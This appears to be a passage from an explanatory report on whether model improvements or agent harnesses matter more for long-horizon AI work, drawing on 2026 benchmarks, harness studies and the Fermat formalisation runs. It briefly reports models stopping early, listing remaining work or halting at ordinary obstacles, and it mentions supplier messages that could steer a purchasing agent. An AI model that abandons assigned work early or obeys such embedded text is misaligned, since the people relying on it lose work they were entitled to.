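After Claude noted the wrong location for a building in Pokémon, the harness supplied the transcript and a model found the mistake in it. The correction needed both, but people disagree about which matters more for long work in general. Some claim that better models make the parts of a harness unnecessary. Others claim that a better harness lets the same model work for longer. Both can be true, because a harness can help a current model and still become unnecessary as models improve. But the first claim suggests that a company whose agent loses track of its task after two hours should wait for the next model, while the second suggests that it should improve its harness now.

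### Supports that newer models made unnecessary

*Harness design for long-running application development*, a March 2026 post by Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran, gives the most detailed account of simplifying a harness. He built applications with a series of Claude models and removed parts of the harness as the models improved.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early near what it treated as its context limit, a behavior called "context anxiety", so an earlier harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and Anthropic later described the resets as "dead weight" with that model. Rajasekaran dropped them and let the agents work in one continuous session with automatic compaction. He kept the planner, the evaluator and the sprints, with the generator building one feature per sprint.

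Rajasekaran asked both this harness and a single agent, each using Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games, with a level editor and a mode for playing the result. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls, because the code that defined them wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. In the harness's version, he could move his character and play, although the character overlapped with a platform when it landed and he got stuck at a wall too high to jump.

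The model was the same in both runs, so this result supports the claim that a better harness gets more from a model. But each setup was run only once, and the budgets were very different. For the same money, the single agent could have tried about 20 times. If each attempt had a 15% chance of producing a working game, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%. Someone would still have to find the working version, which is much of what the evaluator does. The planner had also expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, so the two runs weren't attempts at quite the same program.

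When Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran removed the sprints. The generator then worked coherently for over two hours on a browser-based music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. He kept the planner, because without it the model built a less ambitious program. He also kept the evaluator but moved it to the end of the build, where it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't capture sound. Opus 4.6 could evidently work for longer without being told what to build next, but it still left central features unfinished.

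The music program also comes from a single run. Showing that the newer model made sprints unnecessary would require running both models on the same program several times, with and without sprints. Rajasekaran's explanation is still plausible. He argues that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that the evaluator is worth using only for tasks beyond what the model does reliably by itself. Opus 4.6 could do more tasks reliably by itself than Opus 4.5 could.

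Models still sometimes stop early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a model from November 2026, warns that on long tasks the model sometimes ends its turn with a list of what remains, or stops at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at lower effort settings, and the guide suggests adding an instruction to keep going. The cause may differ from Sonnet 4.5's, but a harness that restarts an agent after it quits early would still be useful.

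### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

If harness parts are temporary supports, the difference in scores between a minimal harness and an elaborate one should shrink as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified that seem to show this. The minimal harness in the table is mini-SWE-agent, at about 200 lines of code. The last column is calculated from the scores.

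| Model | Minimal harness | Developer's own harness | Difference (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4 / 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 8% |

The gap between the harnesses falls from 10.9 points for the oldest Claude model to 4.1 for the newest. But the newest model already solves 77% of the tasks, so it has less room to improve. Measured as the share of failures removed, the better harness's benefit falls much less, from 23% to 18%. The scores also come from different teams, so the harness may not be the only difference.

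The evidence that stronger models depend less on their harness is weak. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran its models in the same seven harnesses. On a set of tasks involving images and other media, the models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a correlation of −0.57. With only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance almost one time in five. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long workflows in several languages, found a counterexample. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate ranged from 69.8% to 92.3% depending on the harness, while GLM-5.1's varied by less than one percentage point.

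### More work from the same model

Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the other claim in *StateHarness* by keeping Claude Sonnet 5 as the working model and extending Claude Code. In their harness, the agent records its current problem and hypothesis, logs its findings and decisions, and notes which files depend on one another. Fixed rules copy the most recent and relevant entries into a short brief for the agent. Before the agent deletes a file or changes how other code must call a function, the harness searches for code, tests and documentation that the change might affect. If the agent shows signs of being stuck, such as repeatedly reading the same file, a separate session reads the full log and suggests a next step.

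| Test | Claude Code alone | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench: whole series of code restructurings completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench: follow-up changes to related files correct | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Five long terminal tasks: average score, out of 1 | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE: bugs fixed in a series | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE: tests that passed before and now fail | 16 | 23 |

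The follow-up changes are the best evidence of improved coherence, because the agent has to remember which other files its edit affected. The gain in completed series is less certain, because the two percentages match 5 and 6 out of 17 and the whole difference may be one series. The extra failures on ChainSWE show that an agent can fix more of its assigned bugs while breaking more of the code that already worked.

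Two examples from Zou and colleagues show that coherence depends on both the model and the harness. In the first, Claude Code alone fixed a bug, ran the tests for that bug and stopped, having broken ten other tests. With StateHarness, the agent had an instruction to rerun the tests for every file it had changed, and it found a failure elsewhere and narrowed its repair. In the second, the agent built a compression program that missed its targets. The agent recorded the shortfall and the harness preserved that record, but the model finished without trying again.

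A more elaborate harness doesn't always improve results. *LongHorizon-Harness*, which uses separate agents to manage, execute and audit the work, raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's score on WeaveBench from 51.8% to 80.7% in its developers' tests. But in Zou and colleagues' ChainSWE test, it fixed 32.5% of the bugs, which was fewer than Claude Code fixed alone, and took more than seven times as long.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from a much simpler addition, a searchable log. The agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover by trying things out. Scores depend on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. The harness logs every action, the agent's plan for it and the resulting board, and the agent can search the log with ordinary programming tools. The comparison agents had the same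 tools and could write notes, but had no log. Each agent could take up to 500 actions per game.

The log raised the average score by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5's average rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. The log helped little in games where the current board mostly shows how the puzzle works, but it helped much more in games where the agent has to work out the rules from earlier moves. In one maze game with two blocks to steer, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

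The log also made the agent less dependent on its context window. When Fox and colleagues lowered the compaction threshold from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, GPT-5.5's score fell without the log but stayed about the same with it, at 44.3%.

But the log helped only because the model could use it well, as Fox and colleagues found when they restricted GPT-5.5's tools.

| What GPT-5.5 could do with the log | Score |
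|---|---|
| Read it | 23.1% |
| Also search it for patterns | 27.2% |
| Also analyse it with Python programs | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than one with all the tools and no log. Most of the gain came from programs the model wrote, some of which replayed earlier moves to check a theory about the rules. A model that programmed badly would presumably have gained much less from the same harness. The choice of model also made a large difference. Fable 5's best of two runs per game averaged 82.1% with the log, compared with 60.1% for GPT-5.5's best of five.

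### One model in two ARC-AGI-3 setups

ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, now tests models in two setups that differ mainly in what they keep between calls. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup uses features from the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning from earlier calls and compacts the context when it gets long.

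ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on games that aren't public, at several settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
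| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45 points in the standard setup but made almost no difference in the adapted one. One likely explanation is that a model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to work out much of the game again, so it benefits more from extra reasoning on each call. Consistent with this, when the model solved the same game at the same effort in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one.

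GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, shows a similar difference. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists it at 100%, which it scored in the adapted setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his November 2026 post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The adapted setup followed a public disagreement between OpenAI and ARC Prize. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. It has since decided to publish both a standard score, which compares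 models under the same conditions, and an adapted score, which shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

These results support both claims. With the official setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November, so better models made a very large difference. But the newest of these models also gained 30 points from two features that mostly give it back its own earlier work.

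Parts of the harness that supply information should stay useful longer than parts that guide the model's behaviour. Resets and sprints compensated for poor judgement about when to stop and how much to attempt at once, so a later model with better judgement may not need them. Better judgement can't replace a log or retained reasoning, because a model can't read text that the harness hasn't sent.

A better model can still reduce how much information it needs by writing better notes. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand. One of its notes used about half a line to record the turn, the player's coordinates and facing direction, and whether the player was carrying anything.

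### Why the credit is hard to divide

The effects of the model and the harness often don't add up. Suppose a company measures how often its agent finishes a long task, with these invented results:

| | Plain harness | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 60% |
| Newer model | 60% | 70% |

The company ends up 50 points better off. If it improves the harness first, the harness seems to add 40 points and the model 10. If it changes the model first, the figures are the other way round. The results themselves don't favour either order. What they do show is how much the two improvements overlap:

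interaction = both improved − only the model improved − only the harness improved + neither improved

= 70 − 60 − 60 + 20 = −30

A negative interaction means that each improvement adds less once the other is in place, as the idea of temporary supports predicts. A positive one means that a better model gains more from the better harness, as one would expect if using a log requires good programming. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the two ARC-AGI-3 setups, the interaction is 100 − 70.3 − 99.9 + 62.7 = −7.5. But GPT-6 Astra was already near the maximum in the adapted setup, so GPT-6.2 Astra had almost no room to improve on it.

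The size of a harness's effect also depends on what it is compared with. The standard ARC-AGI-3 setup discards reasoning that GPT-6 Astra would normally keep in OpenAI's own products. The 37-point difference can accurately be described as a gain from the adapted setup or a loss from the standard one, but only the first description makes the harness sound like the source of the ability.

Harnesses also change how much work the agent does. StateHarness used about 30% more recorded tokens than Claude Code on RefactorBench, and that count omits some of the separate sessions that diagnosed problems, which also ran on a separately configured model. In *AutoLab* (2026), which tests agents on long research and engineering tasks, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in one harness and 0.64 in another. The higher-scoring harness had a prompt written specifically for this kind of task, and the harnesses differed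 greatly in how long they encouraged the agent to keep improving its work. Some of the gain may come from the agent making more attempts rather than keeping to a plan better.

### Crossing models with harnesses

A more informative experiment runs several models in each of several harnesses on the same tasks. Researchers can then split the variation in scores into parts:

total variation = model + harness + interaction + differences between repeated runs

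If the model accounts for a large share of the variation in results, changing the model matters more on average across harnesses. If the interaction between model and harness is large, the best harness depends on the model, and a ranking of models from one harness may not hold in another.

Several groups ran experiments of this kind in 2026, with very different results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 100 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination. The minimal harness didn't compress the context or retry failed actions. The improved one did both, and the full one also checked each step and could return the agent to an earlier state.

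| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by at most 5. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the harness caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026) found that the model mattered far more than the harness, based on 8,025 runs of five models on 107 medical tasks. The table compares that paper's figures with shares calculated from Zhang and colleagues' average scores.

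| Share of the variation | Zhang and colleagues | *MedicalHarness* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3% | 58% |
| Harness | 88% | 12% |
| Interaction | 9%, including chance | 12% |
| Differences between repeated runs | Not separated | 18% |

These shares depend on which models and harnesses the researchers choose, which helps explain the contrast. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with similar scores on a public ranking and built harnesses that ranged from very basic to elaborate. This makes the model's share small and the harness's share large. They limit their claim to models of similar ability and don't present the ratio of 7.8 as universal. The experiment shows that a harness can matter more than the choice among similar models, but not whether it matters more than several years of progress in models.

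Zhang and colleagues also found that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since the differences were only a few points on 100 problems. But other studies found the same pattern. In *PolyWorkBench*, which crossed eight models with four harnesses, the best harness depended on the model. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 combinations in which rankings reversed.

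The disagreement may also be partly due to differences in the kind of work tested. In the part of *MedicalHarness* that tests memory, the harness accounted for 1.45 times as much variance as the model did, among the three main models. This was the only part where the harness mattered more than the model. This single result is consistent with harnesses helping mainly by keeping information available, but it comes from one set of tasks.

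Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the harness to matter. The model receives only what the harness puts into its context, and can correct a mistake only if the harness returns some sign of it. They conclude that long-horizon reliability is a property of the harness, and that better models won't remove the need for one. They are right that the harness controls what information the model gets, but their conclusion is too strong, because reliability also depends on how the model uses that information. GPT-5.5 benefited much more from the same log when it could write programs to search it, and StateHarness's record of missed targets didn't help because the model stopped anyway. Zhang and colleagues also point out that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved. This shows that developers still find harnesses useful, perhaps because they now attempt harder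 tasks, but it doesn't show that the old tasks still need them.

These experiments measure how many tasks an agent completes, and a harness can raise that number without helping the agent stay coherent for longer. For example, better tools might make every step more reliable, which would help on short tasks as well. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test each model with each harness on tasks of several lengths. For each combination, they could then calculate the horizon residual, which is how far success on the whole task falls below what success on its separate stages predicts. If a new harness reduced this shortfall for every model, the longer coherence would come mainly from the harness, and likewise for a new model that reduced it in every harness. Chen and colleagues list separating the model's contribution to long-horizon capability from the harness's as an unresolved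 measurement problem.

### Models and harnesses that develop together

A third position is that developers keep changing models and harnesses in response to each other, so neither claim describes how the field progresses. Rajasekaran's view is close to this. Better models make some parts of a harness unnecessary but also make it worthwhile to attempt tasks that need new parts. He writes that the space of interesting harness combinations "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves.

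Companies often release a new model and an updated harness together. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it also updated Codex, its harness, to operate computers faster. It reported that the combination completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing version of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure is useful to customers, who get both changes at once, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the model and how much from the harness.

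Training can also make a model dependent on the tools and summaries of a particular harness. In *PolyWorkBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both did best in Anthropic's Claude Code and worst in OpenAI's Codex. Training may explain this, although GPT-5.5 did best in Hermes, another developer's harness, rather than in Codex. If training has suited a model to one harness, some of the performance that seems to come from the harness comes from the model's weights.

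Developers can also train a model to depend less on any one harness. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared giving a model a second round of practice on the same task in the same harness with giving it that practice in a different one. Changing the harness improved results on both benchmarks, by 3.0 and 5.9 points when the tests used harnesses of the same general design as in training, and by 1.8 and 2.8 points when they used Claude Code. These modest gains suggest that some of what a model learns about long work can carry over to a harness it hasn't trained in.

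## Systems that are long-horizon by one definition and not by another

Rewriting a large program over several weeks is long-horizon work by all four definitions, but systems that are long in only one respect meet some definitions and not others. Comparing the definitions requires a definite test for each. Suppose work is long by the first definition if its trace exceeds a million-token context window, by the second if it needs a chain of at least 100 dependent actions, and by the third if it would take a skilled person at least eight hours as a single task. The cutoffs of 100 actions and eight hours are arbitrary. The fourth definition concerns how a system achieves length rather than how to measure it. A reasonable test is whether the harness has to carry one goal and the progress towards it across separate contexts or interruptions, without containing a plan for the particular task.

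| Case | Trace exceeds the window | 100 dependent actions | Eight hours of human work | Harness carries the goal forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising 1,000 unrelated documents overnight | Yes | No | No, 1,000 short tasks | No, if a fixed loop picks the documents |
| Purchasing agent that waits weeks for replies | No | No | No | Yes |
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whole team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
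| The same proof, one member of the team | Probably | Depends on its share | Depends on its share | Yes |
| Fresh context for every action of a short repair | Only by the harness's own limit | No | No | Yes |
| Personal assistant with months of memories | Only over all requests together | No | No | No, the requests have separate goals |
| A day's human work in one window | No | Depends on the task | Yes | No |

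### A thousand documents overnight

Suppose an agent writes a 500-token summary of each of 1,000 unrelated 8,000-token reports. Its trace is 8.5 million tokens, enough to fill a one-million-token context window 8.5 times. But each summary takes only two actions, opening the report and writing about it, and no summary depends on another. A person who needed 20 minutes per report would take 333 hours, though METR would still count the work as a 20-minute task done 1,000 times.

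Treating the batch as a single long task creates wrong expectations about failure. If each summary has a 99% chance of being right, about ten of the thousand will be wrong. A chain of 1,000 dependent steps with the same accuracy has a 0.004% chance of finishing without an error. An evaluator who counted the night as a success only if every summary was right would also find a 0.004% chance of success, and might mistake ordinary errors for a loss of coherence.

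A harness that restarts the agent in a loop doesn't necessarily make the work a batch. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compiler project used 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks and cost about $20,000. Each copy ran in a loop that started a new session when the last one ended. But Anthropic left the planning to the model and instructed it to break the problem into small pieces, track its work and decide what to do next. The agents could easily divide up independent failing tests, but they got stuck on compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which they couldn't divide in the same way.

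### A purchasing agent that waits for weeks

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. When a part runs low, the agent gets quotes, chooses a supplier and asks a manager to approve the price. It waits two days for approval, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. If it takes 25 actions at 1,500 tokens each, with 20,000 tokens of instructions, its trace is 57,500 tokens, about 6% of a million-token window. The work might take a human buyer an hour or two, spread over 23 days.

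Part of the disagreement about this agent is over what "long horizon" means, and Prakash notes that he doesn't use it to mean how long an agent can work without interruption. But elapsed time also predicts a kind of failure that the first three definitions don't account for. If a server restarts at random about once every 30 days, the chance of at least one restart during the 23-day order is 1 − e^(−23/30), or 54%. If the agent is active for only ten minutes of that time, the chance of a restart while it is active is about 0.02%.

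Durable execution protects the agent during the waits, much as the event log does in Anthropic's Managed Agents. The runtime, the software that executes the agent's program, saves the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. According to the software blog morling.dev, completed steps don't run again after a crash, so a new process uses the saved quotes instead of requesting new ones. The runtime also has to save the model's answers, since a second call to the model might return a different supplier.

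The runtime also retries failed calls, so an order can reach the supplier twice if the first confirmation is lost. One solution is to give each order a number so the supplier can recognise a repeat.

Prakash stresses that durable doesn't mean correct, and he leaves several problems to the design of the harness. The agent may never see the outcome of an action. The world can change during a wait, for instance if the supplier raises the price after the manager approves it. Programmers may also update the agent's code mid-order, and the old record may not match the new steps. The harness still has to select which parts of the record to show the model and handle text that could steer the agent, such as a supplier's message that the model might mistake for an instruction.

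### Two formalisations of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy the following equation for any n greater than 2:

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalising it means writing out every step in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. Dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days in August 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a second formalisation that took 30 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) gives the exact time as 28.7 hours and reports that the team had 1,000 agents.

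The first team's early attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes the platform as built around a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain how the platform divides the work. An agent can prove that a theorem follows from smaller statements A, B and C before anyone has proved those. Each of them then becomes a separate task, which another agent can complete without even downloading the theorem above it. Nobody can edit a statement after submitting it, so the pieces are certain to fit together:

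proof of the theorem = proof that it follows from A, B and C + proofs of A, B and C

This arrangement makes the chain of dependent actions shorter than the chain of mathematical reasoning. In Prove2Me, one agent can rely on A while another is still proving it, whereas in a 400-move puzzle nobody can make move 200 before move 199. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the first run, records that two of the deepest parts of the argument stayed unproved until the end. An agent proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, and the whole proof was complete within seconds.

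An agent that relies on a false statement wastes its work, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the ninth day, they found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and finished the whole branch that depended on it by 12:54 p.m. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that used it.

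The second team didn't use Prove2Me. Its agents kept finished proofs in a shared Git repository and used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Martin and colleagues chose a type of database that can handle simultaneous changes from 1,000 agents.

| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | One lead and 999 helpers |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
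| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Supplied at the start | The goal in one line, and existing Lean libraries | 60 statements, their definitions, 47 proved lemmas and a one-sentence sketch |
| Who divided the work | Any agent could split a statement | The lead split the work and assigned it |
| Shared state | A graph of statements, with descriptions that agents could search | A Git repository and a database |
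| Direction during the run | Occasional priorities from people | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |

The second run was about nine times as fast, but not all of the speedup can be attributed to the larger team. The second run also used a newer model and started with milestones, definitions and lemmas, whereas the first team had to write most of its own statements.

### How long one Claude agent had to stay coherent

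Judging roughly from the token counts, the team produced an average of about 200,000 output tokens for each of the 29,511 theorems used in the first proof, including failed attempts, reviews and planning. That would fill a fifth of a million-token context window, not counting what the agents read. If the team had 50 agents, each produced 120 million tokens on average, enough to fill such a window 120 times. In the second run, the agents averaged two million tokens each, enough to fill two windows.

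So a typical member probably went through several contexts but had to stay coherent mainly while working on its current statement. The second team's lead had a longer job, because it had to divide and assign work throughout the run.

Some members also built on their own earlier work. On the tenth day of the first run, an agent took 2 hours and 16 minutes to finish a step that another agent had estimated would take weeks. The agent that finished it explained that the hard part was already in a proof it had written on Friday, apparently two days before. It had probably filled its context window many times since then, so it presumably found the proof in saved files.

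Working on separate statements also led to duplicated work. In an assessment that Anthropic published with the timeline, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeated another file's statement word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The repetition makes the proof longer and harder to maintain, though it doesn't make it wrong. An agent can be coherent within its own task without knowing that another agent has already solved the same problem.

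### Whether a team is one agent

If an agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result, only the individual members of the team are agents. By that definition, it is wrong to say that Claude stayed coherent through a five-year project in 30 hours, because no single context held the whole argument and most members needed to understand only a small part of it.

But there is also a good case for treating the team as one agent, because a team can share the single developing picture that coherence requires. The first team kept that picture in the graph, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. That team's early attempts show that capable agents can be incoherent as a team when they don't share such a picture.

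A useful test for treating a team as one system is whether one member's discovery should change what another does next. A thousand agents that each summarise one unrelated document fail this test, so they are a thousand short-horizon agents. The Fermat runs pass it, because a false statement affected everyone whose work relied on it. The team is therefore the right unit for claims about what the project achieved, but claims about how long the model can stay coherent should be based on individual members.

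The choice matters for predicting failure, because a team's success on work that divides well is weak evidence of how it will do on other work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 180 combinations of models, team structures and tasks with equal budgets. Adding agents helped only on tasks that could be divided, and it could severely hurt performance on sequential tasks with many tool calls. The paper's statistical model explained about half of the variation in results, so it is only a rough guide to choosing a team.

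The number of agents is not a good measure of length either. Chen, Lu and colleagues compare a swarm of 30,000 agents, which formalised a textbook in 130,000 lines, with six agents on Prove2Me, which formalised a different textbook in 151,000 lines. The swarm averaged about 4 lines per agent, and the Prove2Me agents about 25,000. The comparison isn't controlled, since the books and models differed, and the 30,000 figure is a count of agent runs, many of which may have been brief.

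### A fresh context for every action

Agents that cleared their context after every action did about as well on ordinary programming repairs as agents that kept the full history. Suppose such a repair takes 40 actions, 50,000 tokens and an hour of a programmer's time. The repair is short by the first three definitions if "window" means what the model can accept, but its trace exceeds the window from the second action on if "window" means what the harness allows. That part of the disagreement is about what "window" means, and stating both limits resolves it.

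The frequent rewriting should still lead to a different kind of failure, because small losses compound just as errors do. Suppose a fact exists only in the agent's description of its progress, and each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of keeping it. The fact survives 40 rewrites 96% of the time, but 1,000 rewrites only 37% of the time. An agent that compacted its context every 120 actions would rewrite the description only eight times in 1,000 actions, and the fact would survive 99% of the time. Good results on a short repair therefore don't show that the method works for a project of 1,000 actions, unless the important facts are also saved in files.

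### Months of memories and minutes of work

A personal assistant that handles ten requests a day at 3,000 tokens each accumulates 5.4 million tokens in six months, enough to fill a million-token context window more than five times. But a single request might need only five actions and might take a person only two minutes to do. Calling this assistant long-horizon confuses having a long-term memory with doing a long task.

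The confusion matters in practice because the assistant fails in a different way from an agent on a long project. It may retrieve an outdated preference or fail to retrieve the right one, even if it carries out each request perfectly. A test with eight-hour programming tasks would not detect these failures. The classification changes if the user asks the assistant to plan a wedding over the same six months, because the guest list affects the choice of venue, which affects the catering, and the assistant has to keep one plan consistent throughout.

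### A day's work in one context window

An agent that takes 400 steps of 1,500 tokens each, with 20,000 tokens of instructions, has a trace of 620,000 tokens. The trace fits in a million-token window, even if the task would take a person eight hours, which is long in human time. The task might need 100 dependent actions if it involves tracing a fault through a complex system, but not if it involves adding 50 unrelated buttons.

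The definitions imply different risks. The harness never has to summarise anything, so no early decision can be lost in a handover. But the agent can still make a mistake that affects later steps, lack knowledge the expert has, or overlook a fact in its crowded context. Better summaries would not help this agent, but they would become important if the company moved the same job to a model with a 200,000-token window.

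### Which definition suits which purpose

The window definition is the most useful one for engineers, provided they also ask how far back the agent needs to remember. If they considered only the size of the trace, they would build an elaborate memory for the thousand-document task, which needs only a list. They should also consider how long the work will take in clock time, which none of the four definitions measures directly. The purchasing agent needs a durable record even though its whole trace fits in the window, and a team like those in the Fermat runs needs a shared record of who is doing what.

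The number of dependent actions is the most useful measure for evaluators, because they can lengthen the chain while keeping the steps about equally difficult, then check whether success falls faster than ordinary errors would explain. The fourth definition is a reminder to report the harness along with the model, and to state whether one agent or a team produced the result.

Human hours work better for forecasters because they relate an agent's abilities to the work people do, and several years of measurements already exist. They are much less informative for projects as large as the Fermat proof. Nobody has measured how many hours of human work the whole proof would take. Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London is funded from 2024 to 2029 and doesn't aim for a complete proof in that time. The project is also far longer than any task in METR's early 2026 suite.

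Human hours also don't show how soon a team of agents will finish. Even the agents' own estimates were poor. On the fifth morning of the first run, their plan put the rest of one major theorem at one to three weeks, and they completed it that evening. The finishing time depends on how much of the work the agents can do at once:

elapsed time ≥ the larger of (total agent time / number of agents) and (time for the longest chain)

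Suppose a project needs 10,000 hours of agent time and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 20 hours. A hundred agents would need at least 100 hours and a thousand would need at least 20, but using ten thousand wouldn't lower that 20-hour minimum.
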